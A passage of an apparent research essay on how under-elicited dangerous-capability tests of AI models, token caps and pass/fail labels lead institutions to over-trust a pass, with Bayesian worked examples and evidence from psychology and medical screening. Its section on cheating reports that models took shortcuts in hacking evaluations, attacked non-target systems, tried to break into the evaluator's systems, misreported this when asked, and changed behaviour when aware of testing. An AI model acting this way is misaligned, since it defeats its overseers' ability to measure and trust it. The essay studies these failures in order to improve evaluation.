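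AISI has tested this pattern only in hacking and software, and individual tasks differ widely from it. But the pattern is a problem for dangerous capability tests, because the long tasks usually most resemble a real attack. In Bova and colleagues' model, evaluators miss far more of the most dangerous AI models if nobody has built harder tests for the top of the scale. A token cap can have the same effect even when hard tests exist.

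### Earlier comparisons

Elicitation involves more than budget, and some of the largest recorded gaps predate AISI's experiments. When other researchers reran one set of hacking tests that Meta had used, with better elicitation, the score rose from 5% to 100%. Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, where METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Sonnet 3.7, the newer model Anthropic was assessing at the time, scored 0.24. The difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models, although Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

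Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting a single attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The better number depends on who will use the model. People who can easily tell a good result from a bad one will ask for several and keep the best, so they would get something closer to 0.72, while 0.15 is the better estimate for anyone who has to rely on the first result.

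Several small shortcomings can also add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, give an example in which a test falls a little short in nine ways, such as the choice of tools or prompts. If each shortfall independently lowers the model's performance by 5%, 63% is left. At 10% each, 39% is left. They acknowledge that real shortfalls are not independent, and a good choice in one place can make up for a bad one elsewhere.

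They mainly study academic research on what AI can do in fields such as medicine and law, where readers often can't tell how the researchers ran the model. Of the papers on reasoning models (which can work through a problem at length before answering) that they checked in full, only 21% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Dangerous capability tests may well be better documented, but a reader who doesn't know the settings can't judge how much a low score means.

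### When a low score leads to a wrong decision

An elicitation gap causes a wrong decision only if the model's measured and true capabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold for action. Suppose an institution requires strong safeguards once a model's horizon on hacking tasks reaches a set length. AISI's two estimates for the frontier are 2 hours and 14 hours, so the model would exceed a 1-hour threshold on either budget and fall short of a 20-hour threshold on either, though an attacker with an even larger budget might still get it to 20 hours. The capped test leads to a different decision from the larger-budget test only if the threshold is between 2 and 14 hours.

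If the line is at 8 hours, the frontier model passes the capped test even though it is well over the line. On the trend AISI measured with the small budget, the measured horizon would take two more doublings, or about nine months, to rise from 2 hours to 8. Until then, if the institution relied on the capped test alone, it would keep releasing models that were over the line without strong safeguards.

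Meta's hacking tests greatly understated what the model could do, but this did not lead to a wrong decision. The tests seemed to rule out dangerous hacking ability, and the rerun showed that they had not. The conclusion that the model was not dangerous was still correct, even though the reasoning behind it was bad. The tests were evidently too easy for even a perfect score to show danger.

A lucky conclusion like this one is easy to mistake for a sign that the test works. In the worked example, 94 of 100 models pass the weak test, and 80 of those are harmless. An institution that took every pass as proof of safety would be right about 85% of the models that passed, mainly because most of the models were harmless to begin with. If it had declared all 100 models safe without testing them, it would have been right about 80% of them.

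Whether a gap between a model's measured and actual capabilities matters depends on what score would change the company's decision. Companies often leave out this threshold when they announce that a model is safe, so outsiders can't tell whether a rerun that doubled the score would have changed the decision.

### Scores that are too high

Tests can also overstate what a model can do if the model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried it in some of the hacking tests. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer. One test was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake, and a model taking it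 ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

If nobody notices the shortcut, the model gets credit for an ability it may not have. AISI's staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, no cheating has inflated those results. Asking the model is not a reliable substitute, because when AISI asked, models didn't consistently admit what they had tried, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Checking takes time, and in the worst case cheating can make a result unusable. AISI writes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

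The worked example assumes no false alarms, but we can add some to compare their effect with that of misses. Suppose the strong test, with a sensitivity of 0.9, also flags a tenth of the harmless models. Out of a hundred models, 18 dangerous and 8 harmless ones now get safeguards, at a loss of 26 units, and the 2 dangerous models that pass still do 20 units of harm between them. The total loss is 46, so the value of the test falls from 0.62 to 0.54. If instead the sensitivity drops to 0.8 and there are no false alarms, the value falls to 0.44. Missing another tenth of the dangerous models therefore lowers the value more than twice as much as flagging a tenth of the harmless ones, even though there are four times as many harmless models.

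Cheating can cause errors in both directions, though. An evaluator who marks a task as unsolved because the model cheated may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. A model that can break into the testing software has also shown some hacking ability, if not the ability the task was meant to measure. Longer attempts presumably also give a model more opportunities to cheat, so evaluators who raise the budget to avoid missing a capability will have more transcripts to check for false successes.

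Models also often recognise that they are being tested, and this occasionally changes their behaviour, as Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI write in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*.

### From a gap in scores to a sensitivity

AISI's budget experiments show how much a score changes when the evaluators try harder. None of the numbers above is a measure of sensitivity, $s$, and even a precisely measured gap is compatible with almost any value of $s$.

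To see why, suppose a capped test always shows a seventh of a model's true horizon, as it would if AISI's 14-hour figure were correct and every model had the same gap. If the line stays at 8 hours, the test reveals the capability only in models whose true horizon is at least 56 hours. The same sevenfold gap then gives $s=0$ if all the dangerous models that the institution ever tests have true horizons between 8 and 56 hours, because the test catches none of them, and $s=1$ if they are all above 56 hours, because it catches every one.

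As in the model of Bova and colleagues, the effect of understating capabilities depends on how far over the line the dangerous models are, which the institution doesn't know. Developers test each new model as it comes, so if capabilities grow fairly steadily, there is some reason to expect the first dangerous models to be only a little way over the line, where an under-elicited test is most likely to miss them.

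False alarms make the evidence from a pass weaker still. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the general rule for a test that finds nothing. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the test brings out the harmful behaviour if the risk is elevated, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so if the risk is acceptable. A result that finds nothing multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

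$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

With no false alarms, $q_0$ is zero and this is the factor of $1-s$ from the worked example. With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$, the odds fall to a ninth of their previous value. But with $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.85$ they fall only to two thirds, even though the test is just as good at catching elevated risk. For a pass to be reassuring, the test must therefore rarely flag acceptable models, as well as having a high success rate at eliciting harmful behaviour.

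Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula. Measuring the real rates is harder than measuring a gap, which takes only one model and the money to rerun the test with a bigger budget. To estimate $s$ directly, evaluators need a set of models that they already know have the capability, perhaps because someone planted it, and must count how many the test detects.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from many countries, calls current tests "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". An institution can make a good decision without ruling the capability out completely, but it needs a rough idea of $s$. In the worked example, a pass justifies dropping the safeguards only if $s$ is above 5/9. An institution that knows its test understates horizons sevenfold still can't tell whether $s$ is above 5/9, so it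 has to guess.

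## Trusting a pass more than it deserves

Suppose the institution in the worked example guesses that its test has a sensitivity of 0.9, when the true figure is 0.3. It makes no other mistake. Its prior of 0.2 is right, it applies Bayes' rule correctly, and it picks the act with the lowest expected loss. It therefore expects the test to be worth 0.62, the same as the strong test.

In fact only 6 of the 20 dangerous models in every hundred fail. The other 14 pass along with the 80 harmless ones. The institution now puts the probability of danger for each of these 94 models at 0.024, so it releases them all without safeguards. Safeguards on the 6 models that failed cost 6, and the 14 dangerous models do 140 units of harm, so the total loss is 146, or 1.46 per model. Without the test, the institution would have put safeguards on every model and lost 1 per model. The value of the test is

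$$1-1.46=-0.46$$

The institution would have done better without the test, even though the test was free and never raised a false alarm. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which concerns what a reasoner expects by their own probabilities. The test is worth 0.62 by the institution's own probabilities.

The institution may take a long time to notice that the test's sensitivity is 0.3 rather than 0.9. It expects 18 models in a hundred to fail and only 6 do, but releasing a hundred models takes a long time. If the first ten all pass, the institution should be somewhat suspicious, because that result is about four times as likely with a sensitivity of 0.3 as with 0.9. But it could also conclude that its models are safer than it had feared.

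### The break-even sensitivity

How good does a test have to be before it's safe to act on a pass? Let $p$ be the prior, $L$ the harm from a dangerous model without safeguards, and $c$ the cost of safeguards. Suppose the institution acts on the result, so it protects the models that fail and drops safeguards for those that pass. A fraction $ps$ of the models fail, and each costs $c$. A fraction $p(1-s)$ are dangerous but pass, and each does harm $L$. The expected loss is

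$$psc+p(1-s)L$$

If the institution ignores the result and keeps the safeguards on everything, it loses $c$. Acting on the result is better when the expression above is smaller than $c$, and rearranging gives

$$s>\frac{pL-c}{p(L-c)}$$

With the numbers in the example, the right-hand side is $(2-1)/(0.2\times 9)$, or about 0.56. (The formula assumes that $pL$ is greater than $c$, so that safeguards are the better choice without a test.)

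Now consider a correct reasoner who sees a pass. The probability of danger is $p(1-s)/(1-ps)$, and the reasoner keeps the safeguards if this probability times $L$ is greater than $c$. Multiplying both sides by $1-ps$ gives

$$p(1-s)L>c-psc$$

which is the condition for acting on the result to be worse than ignoring it. Acting on a pass therefore does harm exactly where a correct reasoner would have kept the safeguards. Models that fail get safeguards under either policy, so the two policies differ only in how they treat models that pass, and those are the models the correct reasoner is deciding about.

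When the test's sensitivity $s$ is below the break-even point of 5/9, an ideal institution ignores a pass, so the test is worth zero. An institution that trusts the test too much still acts on a pass, which makes the test worth $1.8s-1$. That is −0.46 at a sensitivity of 0.3 and −1 if the test never detects anything.

So the institution's estimate of $s$ matters only in which side of 5/9 it falls on. If the true value is 0.3, an estimate of 0.6 does as much damage as an estimate of 0.9. An institution that believes 0.9 when the true value is 0.6 still gains 0.08 from having the test, though this is less than it expected.

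An institution that doesn't know $s$ can use its probability-weighted average, because the expected loss is linear in $s$. If it thinks 0.3 and 0.9 are equally likely, the average is 0.6 and it should act on a pass. By its own probabilities, doing so is worth 0.08, the average of −0.46 at 0.3 and 0.62 at 0.9. If it instead gives 0.3 a 60% chance, the average is 0.54 and it should keep the safeguards.

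This requires the institution to put probabilities on $s$. People who are unwilling to do that may turn down information, like the cautious bettor in Bradley and Steele's urn example. *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko in which information had negative value for most of the participants who disliked unknown probabilities. The institution in the example has the opposite problem, because it is sure that its test is good.

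### Severe harms need better tests

The break-even sensitivity rises with the harm a missed model can do. In the table, the prior stays at 0.2, the cost of safeguards stays at 1, and the institution always drops safeguards after a pass.

| Harm from a dangerous model without safeguards | Break-even sensitivity | Value of acting on passes if $s=0.3$ | Value of acting on passes if $s=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
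| 10 | 0.56 | −0.46 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.79 | −1.86 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.92 | −6.06 | −0.18 |
| 100 | 0.96 | −13.06 | −1.18 |

At a harm of 50, even the strong test is no longer good enough. It helps to look at the highest miss rate the institution can tolerate, which is one minus the break-even sensitivity:

$$\frac{c(1-p)}{p(L-c)}$$

When $L$ is much larger than $c$, doubling the harm roughly halves this rate. At a harm of 100, the test can miss at most about 4 in 100 dangerous models. To establish a miss rate that low, an evaluator would need many models known to have the capability. A higher prior also raises the required sensitivity. If half of the models are dangerous and the harm is again 10, the break-even sensitivity is 0.89.

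An institution that overrates the test but still calculates its expected loss has some protection against its mistake. If it believes that the probability of danger after a pass is 0.024, it expects to lose $0.024L$ by dropping the safeguards. For harms above 41, this is more than the safeguards cost, so it keeps them. With a true sensitivity of 0.3, its mistake does damage only for harms between about 7 and 41, and the damage is greatest just below 41, where the test is worth −4.8. An institution that treats a pass as proof of harmlessness drops the safeguards however severe the harm would be, so its expected loss keeps growing with the harm, as the lower rows of the table show.

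### Other ways to make the same mistake

A pass from the weak test should lower the institution's belief from 0.2 to 0.149, but the institution lowers it to 0.024. This is over-updating, which means that the belief moves past the correct posterior. An institution under-updates if its belief moves from the prior toward the correct posterior but stops before reaching it.

People can over-update even when they judge the sensitivity correctly. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) observe in *The Perils of Overreaction* that a person who starts from the wrong prior will overreact to one of a test's two results, by the standards of someone with the right prior. Suppose an institution knows that $s$ is 0.3 but thinks the prior is 0.12. Without a test, it would use safeguards, since 0.12 is above the threshold of 0.1. A pass lowers its belief to 0.087, so it drops the safeguards. The true prior is still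 0.2, so the test is worth −0.46 to this institution as well.

They also consider Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag's model of confirmation bias, in which people sometimes mistake evidence against their beliefs for evidence in favour of them. An institution that thinks its AI model is probably harmless might explain away a failed test as a fluke or a fault in the set-up. If it has the strong test but explains away four failures in every ten, only 54% of dangerous models end up with safeguards because of the test. This is just below the break-even sensitivity, so the institution would do slightly better with no test. An auditor would still measure the test's sensitivity as 0.9, because nothing is wrong with the test itself.

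### Why under-updating is safer

Under-updating is a much milder error, because someone who under-updates is never worse off with some information than with none. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, credits this result to Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023).

The reason is that the expected advantage of any other act over the default changes linearly as a belief moves from the prior towards the correct posterior. At the prior, this advantage is zero or negative, because the default was the best choice there. If an under-updater switches to another act, its advantage must be at least zero at the belief they stopped at. The correct posterior lies further along the same line, so the advantage there is at least as large. Every switch an under-updater makes is therefore at least as good as the default by the correct probabilities. When they should switch and don't,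 they keep the default, which they would have chosen without the test.

Someone who over-updates moves past the correct posterior, so this argument no longer works. The other act can then look better to them even though it is worse at the correct posterior.

In an example from Whitmeyer, two states are equally likely, and a person can either do nothing, which yields 0, or act, which yields 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad one. Acting is worthwhile only if the probability of the good state is above 3/5. The person first sees a signal, which is either low or high. A low signal occurs only in the bad state. A high signal, which comes up eight times in nine, should raise the probability of the good state from 1/2 to 9/16. That is still below 3/5, so someone who updates correctly does nothing after either signal and gets 0. Someone who over-updates to 5/8 after a high signal will act, expecting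 to gain 1.25, but at the correct probability their expected loss is 1.875. Averaged over both signals, they end up about 1.67 worse off than if they had seen no signal.

As with the weak test, the signal points in the right direction but is too weak to justify changing the decision, and the over-updater changes it anyway. If we multiply all the payoffs by a thousand, the cut-off stays at 3/5 and the loss becomes 1,667.

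Von Beringe and Whitmeyer generalize this by imagining an adversary who wants to harm the reader as much as possible. The adversary knows the prior, the test and how the reader updates, but doesn't see the result. After the reader has seen it, the adversary offers a choice of acts, and the reader may decline them all. If the reader over-updates on even one result of a two-result test, the adversary can offer a single act that no correct reasoner would take after either result but that this reader will sometimes take. The adversary can then make the expected loss arbitrarily large by raising the stakes.

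An under-updater can't be exploited in this way. This remains true if the under-updating is erratic, as long as the belief always lands somewhere between the prior and the correct posterior. For tests with two results, such as pass and fail, the condition is exact: a reader is safe from every such adversary if and only if they under-update. (When someone's model of the evidence is wrong, cautious updating can even beat Bayes' rule, according to *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025).)

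According to the theorem, an over-updater will lose heavily in some decision, but most of its decisions may be fine. In the worked example, over-updating matters only if the threshold for safeguards lies between the institution's belief (0.024) and the correct posterior (0.149). Real institutions also don't usually face an opponent who designs their decisions to hurt them.

But an institution is most likely to run a test that it thinks could change its decision, which means it already expects a pass to take its belief below the threshold. One of the two conditions for harm is then met, and the institution avoids harm only if the correct posterior is also below the threshold. In this respect, even a sensible institution chooses tests as an adversary would.

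### More information can hurt an under-updater

People who update too little are not harmed by getting some information instead of none, but they can do worse with more information than with less. Whitmeyer shows this using the same payoffs and a person who always moves their belief half as far as they should.

Suppose this person's test has two results. A low result proves that the state is bad, and a high result should raise the probability of the good state to 3/4. After a high result they move only to 5/8, but this is above the 3/5 needed to act, so they act and gain 5 on average. A more detailed test splits the high result into a middle result, which should raise the probability to 5/8, and a top result, which should raise it to 7/8. Someone who updated correctly would act on both and still gain 5 on average. This person moves only to 9/16 after the middle result, so they don't act on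 it, and their average gain falls to about 4.58, which is still much better than the 0 they would get without a test.

Something similar can happen with a capability test. Take an institution that moves its belief two thirds as far as it should. After a pass on the strong test, it lowers its probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.083 instead of the correct 0.024, so it drops the safeguards and gains the full 0.62. Now suppose the evaluators also report whether a model came close to solving the tasks. Of the 82 models that pass, 16 came close, and one of those is dangerous. The correct probability for these models is 1/16 (0.0625), which still doesn't justify safeguards, but the institution only goes down to 0.108 and keeps them. It loses 16 units to prevent 10 units of harm, and the value of the test falls from 0.62 to 0.56.

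Whitmeyer proves that this problem is almost unavoidable. He considers rules in which the correct posterior determines what a person ends up believing. Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and always helps in at least one decision. If we require only that more information never hurts, then with two states a person may also refuse to let their belief go above some ceiling or below some floor. With three or more states, the only continuous alternative to Bayes' rule that meets this weaker requirement is to hold the same belief whatever the evidence.

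Trusting a pass too much can still lead to much larger losses than trusting it too little. In the worked example, an under-updater who fails to act on a pass from the strong test forgoes at most 0.62 per model. An over-updater's loss has no such limit, because it grows with the harm a missed model can do.

### Which way do people err?

Weak tests would rarely do the damage described here if most people changed their beliefs too little in response to evidence. The economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed the laboratory evidence in 2019 and concluded that "Underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias". In the classic experiment, participants know the mix of coloured balls in each of two bags. They see a ball drawn from one of the bags and say how likely it is to have come from each. They usually change their beliefs less than they should. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that people may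 err in this direction because it is safer.

However, these experiments rarely used weak evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) looked at the studies in Benjamin's review in which people saw a single ball or card. In all of those studies, the evidence pointed to the right answer at least three times in five. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 500 people and 16 strengths of evidence, using two decks of cards with different proportions of spades and diamonds. When a card pointed to the right deck more than about 64% of the time, people changed their beliefs too little on average, and below that they changed them too much. They treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two thirds as strong.

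Augenblick and colleagues think this happens because people know which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they treat it as moderately strong. They found the same pattern when 500 basketball fans judged a team's chances at different points in a game, in betting on about 260,000 sporting events, and in some 20 years of prices for options on the US stock market. Option prices moved too much when expiry was months away and the daily news meant little, and too little in the last two weeks. Large stakes evidently don't eliminate the bias. In an earlier version of the paper, participants could also buy evidence, and they bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

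### How much over-updating would it take?

In the worked example, a harmless model always passes and a dangerous one passes with probability $1-s$, so a pass is as informative as a card that points to the right deck with probability $1/(2-s)$. That probability is 0.59 for the weak test, in the range where people update too much, and 0.91 for the strong test, where they update too little.

The size of the bias matters as well as its direction. If people read a pass as they read the cards, then by the curve Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their first experiment, the average participant would treat a pass from the weak test as about 13% stronger than it is. Their belief would fall to 0.143 instead of the correct 0.149. To bring it below 0.1, they would have to treat the pass as about 2.3 times as strong as it is. With the strong test, their belief would fall to about 0.045, which is still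 too high but low enough for them to drop the safeguards. So the average participant would make the right decision with both tests.

A bias of this size matters only when the decision is close. If a dangerous model did 6.9 units of harm instead of 10, the average reader would wrongly drop the safeguards after a pass from the weak test and lose about 0.03 per model. Some readers would do worse, because the bias varied a lot between people and was stronger in those with less practice or lower scores on a reasoning test.

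The institution in the example makes a much larger error. By believing that $s$ is 0.9 when it is 0.3, it treats a pass as about 6.5 times as strong as it is. The card players couldn't easily go so wrong, because they knew how many cards of each suit were in each deck. Augenblick and colleagues assume that people form reasonable estimates of how strong the evidence is, and say that their theory may fail when those estimates are systematically biased. Readers who don't know that a test was under-elicited will have biased estimates of this sort.

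### Which experiments resemble a capability test?

People can also overreact to evidence when there are more than two possibilities. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, ran the bag experiment with 3,856 participants and between two and eleven bags. With two equally likely bags, people under-updated, as in the older studies. They over-updated once there were three bags, and did so most with eleven. The overreaction was also greater when the evidence was weaker. Ba and colleagues explain that people can't keep many possibilities in mind, so they concentrate on the one that fits the evidence best. For example, an investor who sees a young company's share price rise thinks of the next Google and neglects the middling outcomes.

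In these respects, a capability test looks more like the experiments with many bags. Danger comes in degrees, though the worked example has only two levels, and a pass from an under-elicited test is weak evidence. A pass fits best with the model being harmless, so someone reading the result is likely to focus on that possibility.

But a pass is usually the expected result, and Ba and colleagues found that this leads people to under-update. In some of their two-bag trials, one bag had a 70% chance of being the right one from the start. When the ball supported that bag, people moved their belief in the wrong direction nearly 30% of the time, and when the evidence was weak, even the average movement was in the wrong direction. Ba and colleagues attribute this to a pull towards even odds, which can outweigh weak confirming evidence. Someone who reacts this way and thinks a model is 80% likely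 to be harmless might become more worried after a pass, and so keep the safeguards. The theory also predicts under-updating in some complex settings where people are unsure how the evidence relates to the truth, as they often are with capability tests.

People don't always under-update in simple settings either. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), participants overreacted in every condition, including a plain urn task. Among those whose answers best fitted a Bayesian pattern, the average strength of reaction in the urn task was about 2.1, where 1 would be correct. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* offers one reason the results are mixed. People who neglect a single feature of the evidence overreact when the evidence is weak and underreact when it is strong, but this pattern may not hold when they neglect several features at once. The reader of a capability test could easily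 neglect several, such as the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts.

I don't think we can tell from these experiments whether a typical reader's beliefs shift too far after a pass. They do support the more limited claim that people respond to weak and strong evidence more alike than they should. This can be dangerous or harmless for someone deciding about safeguards, depending on how strong they think a typical pass is. The crossover point in the card experiment corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.44. A reader who treated every pass as if it came from a test with that sensitivity would keep the safeguards in the worked example, since 0.44 is below the break-even sensitivity of 0.56. A reader who had heard that the evaluators were experts and the test was rigorous might treat every pass as if $s$ were 0.9, and would lose 0.46 per model whenever $s$ was really 0.3.

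## Pass/fail labels and repeated passes

People can easily overrate a test if they hear only that the model passed. The evaluators know much more, such as how many tasks the model solved, how close it came on the others and how many tokens it could use. A "pass" or "fail" label discards this information. The label can't leave readers worse off if they know where the threshold was and how hard the evaluators tried, but the harm comes when people repeat it without those facts.

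### What a label discards

Suppose the weak test in the worked example has three grades. For a hundred models, the results are as follows.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the tasks | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Came close | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Came nowhere near | 4 | 70 | 0.054 |

An ideal institution that sees the grades uses safeguards on the 26 models in the top two rows and drops them for the other 74. It loses 26 for safeguards and 40 for harm from the 4 dangerous models it releases without them. The total loss is 0.66 per model, so the graded test is worth 0.34. If the evaluators report only "pass" or "fail", the bottom two rows merge into 94 passes, each with a 0.149 probability of being dangerous. The institution then keeps the safeguards on every model, and the test is worth 0.

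Reducing the grades to a pass/fail label loses 0.34, but an institution that knows $s$ is still no worse off than it would be without a test. In Blackwell's terms, the label is a garbling of the grades, and having no test is less informative still. If the institution is told only "pass" and assumes a sensitivity of 0.9, it releases all 94 models without safeguards and the test is worth −0.46, as before.

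Moving the pass/fail threshold can sometimes recover the useful information that the label discards. If coming close counts as failing, 26 models fail, and the label leads to the same decisions as the grades. But the new threshold may not suit other readers. Someone for whom a dangerous model does only 1.5 units of harm wants safeguards when the probability of danger is above 2/3. With the grades, they would add safeguards to the 6 models that solved the tasks. With the new label, they would add none, because only 16 of the 26 models that failed are dangerous (0.62), which is below 2/3. Medical researchers often split measurements into two groups because it makes results easier to present, but according to *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, the statistical analysis doesn't require it.

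### Treating graded evidence as two categories

People also make such splits in their own heads. *The Binary Bias* (Fisher and Keil, 2018) reports six studies of this with 1,851 participants in all. In one study, 605 people each read 17 claims on a single topic and then rated the evidence as a whole (Association for Psychological Science, *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*). For example, one group of scientists might have found that a medication makes hunger twice as likely, and another that it makes hunger four times less likely. Participants' ratings were associated with the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other, with weak and strong claims counting the same. The first claim they read also influenced them. The bias appeared again with bar charts, pie charts, menu prices and factories' carbon emissions.

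Someone who summed up capability tests this way would weigh three weak passes against one failure and conclude that the model was probably safe, even though a single failure in the worked example proves that it is dangerous.

Experts seem to have this habit too. In *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020) showed 113 researchers the results of invented drug trials and asked them to rate from 0 to 1 how confident they were that the drug increased body weight. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the drug does nothing, and many fields call a result "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. The evidence is nearly the same at 0.04 and 0.06, but average confidence fell by 0.19 between them when participants read the results as text, and by 0.23 when they saw a standard chart. It fell by 0.10 to 0.13 with charts that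 showed the evidence fading gradually. The drop was largest among the specialists in statistics and machine learning.

Participants applied the 0.05 threshold themselves, although nobody had labelled these results for them. The text version also gave them the exact p-value, the estimated effect and its margin of error. People may therefore still read only the verdict when a score is printed next to it, although the way evaluators present the score can help.

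### Labels as anchors

A label can also distort how people interpret later information. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means giving early information too much weight and adjusting too little afterwards.

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for this bias in 108,019 visits to US veterans' emergency departments by patients who had a diagnosis of heart failure and were short of breath. Heart failure can cause shortness of breath, but so can a blood clot in the lungs. Before the doctor saw the patient, a nurse wrote down the reason for the visit, and in about 4% of cases the note mentioned heart failure. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they found that doctors tested for a clot in 8.8% of these visits, compared with 13.4% of the others, and took about 15 minutes longer when they did test. Doctors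 found a clot during the visit in 0.08% of these cases, compared with 0.23% of the others. But within 30 days, about the same share of patients in each group had a diagnosed clot (1.2% and 1.1%), so the note seems to have delayed diagnoses without reflecting any real difference in risk.

This was not an experiment, so the nurses may have known something the records don't show, or the patients may have told the doctor what they told the nurse. The 30-day figures are also imprecise. But even at the low end of the margin of error, patients with the note would have had only about a fifth less risk of a clot, while doctors tested them a third less often.

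Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms in place of a diagnosis. A capability test report could similarly describe what the model did before giving any verdict. Anchors can also be useful. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) points out that doctors can deliberately use well-founded base rates as reference points, and someone interpreting a pass could use the test's sensitivity in the same way.

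### False reassurance after medical screening

If people naturally overrate a pass, the effect might show up in medicine, where millions of people get negative results from imperfect tests. Doctors have long worried that people treat a negative screening result as a "certificate of health" and become careless.

Controlled trials have mostly found small effects or none. *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?* (Cooper, Harvie and French, 2017) reviewed nine studies that compared people who had received a negative result with people who hadn't been screened. The studies used 55 measures, covering perceived risk, worry, self-rated health and habits such as smoking and diet. The differences were typically small and few were statistically significant, though the studies had a high risk of bias.

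One of the larger trials offered lung scans to a random half of about 4,000 people in the UK at high risk of lung cancer, of whom 1,546 smoked. Brain, Carter and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of low-dose CT screening on smoking cessation among high-risk participants*, found that 14% of the screened smokers who replied had quit about two weeks after their results, compared with 8% of the unscreened. If everyone who didn't reply is counted as still smoking, the odds of quitting over a period of up to two years were 0.90 times as high for smokers with a clear scan as for unscreened smokers (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.40). Among those who did reply, 15% of the smokers with clear scans had quit, compared with 21% of the unscreened, an odds ratio of 0.65 (0.41 to 1.04). Brain and colleagues conclude that screening doesn't falsely reassure smokers, but their data are also consistent with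 a moderate amount of false reassurance.

A Norwegian trial of bowel screening did find a tiny effect. *Impact of colorectal cancer screening on future lifestyle choices* (Larsen, Grotmol and colleagues, 2007) compared about 7,000 people invited for screening with 7,000 who weren't. Three years later, the invited group had gained 0.24 kg more weight on average and had improved slightly less on exercise, smoking and diet. People with a negative result gained half a kilogram more than those with a positive one. After eleven years, the screened group had still improved slightly less. But *Bowel Cancer Screening May Have Small Unwanted Lifestyle Effect* (Berstad, 2014) reports that people with positive results had now improved less than those with negative ones, which false reassurance can't easily explain.

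Some patients get less reassurance from a test than their doctors intend. *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients* (Petrie and Sherriff, 2013) discusses a meta-analysis of tests that doctors ordered when serious disease was unlikely, often to reassure the patient.

The clearest signs of harm come from people who had some other reason to worry. For *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* (2018), Barnett, Weller and colleagues interviewed 26 people diagnosed with bowel cancer after a negative stool test. In the UK's pilot programmes, between 30% and 50% of cancers in the screened population were found between screenings, because the test had missed them or because they had grown since. Interviewees had taken the result as an "all clear" or said that they had "passed". Most didn't think about the result when their symptoms began,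 but some of those who did played the symptoms down and waited longer to see a doctor. One man was falsely reassured even though he recalled that the letter had clearly told him to see a doctor about any symptoms.

These interviews show how false reassurance can happen but not how common it is, because everyone interviewed had cancer. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of patients who had gone to a doctor with symptoms and been told they didn't have cancer. In a survey of 3,005 women with breast symptoms, the most common reason for not seeing a doctor about a lump, given by 15.7%, was having already seen a doctor about it. Most of the 19 studies were small and retrospective.

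An institution deciding about safeguards is more like a patient with symptoms than a healthy person invited for a scan. It already has grounds for concern, and it wants to use the result to decide whether to keep a burdensome protection. The screening trials mostly measured whether people kept up healthy habits, which they had good reason to do whatever the scan showed. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how institutions interpret a pass, but they are evidence against assuming that everyone who gets a negative result becomes less careful.

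### Counting the same pass three times

Models often pass several tests, and three passes sound much more convincing than one. Suppose three evaluators each run a test with a sensitivity of 0.3, and a model passes all three. If the tests miss dangerous models independently, a dangerous model has a probability of $0.7^3=0.343$ of passing them all. The combined sensitivity is therefore about 0.66, and the probability of danger after three passes is

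$$\frac{0.2\times 0.343}{0.2\times 0.343+0.8}=0.079$$

This is below 0.1, so the institution drops the safeguards. After only two passes the probability would have been 0.109, and it would have kept them. The institution expects the three tests to be worth about 0.18 per model.

Now suppose the three evaluators share the same weak elicitation. They might all cap the model at 2.5 million tokens when the tasks need 10 million. Of the 20 dangerous models in every hundred, 14 pass the first test and the same 14 pass the other two, so the later passes add no information. The combined sensitivity is still 0.3 and the probability of danger 0.149. Acting on the passes is worth −0.46, not the roughly +0.18 the institution expected.

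The institution got the sensitivity of each test exactly right. Its only mistake was to treat the tests as independent.

Real tests probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a share $h$ of dangerous models is out of reach of all three tests, which catch the rest independently, and each test still has an overall sensitivity of 0.3. The combined sensitivity is then

$$(1-h)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{0.3}{1-h}\right)^3\right]$$

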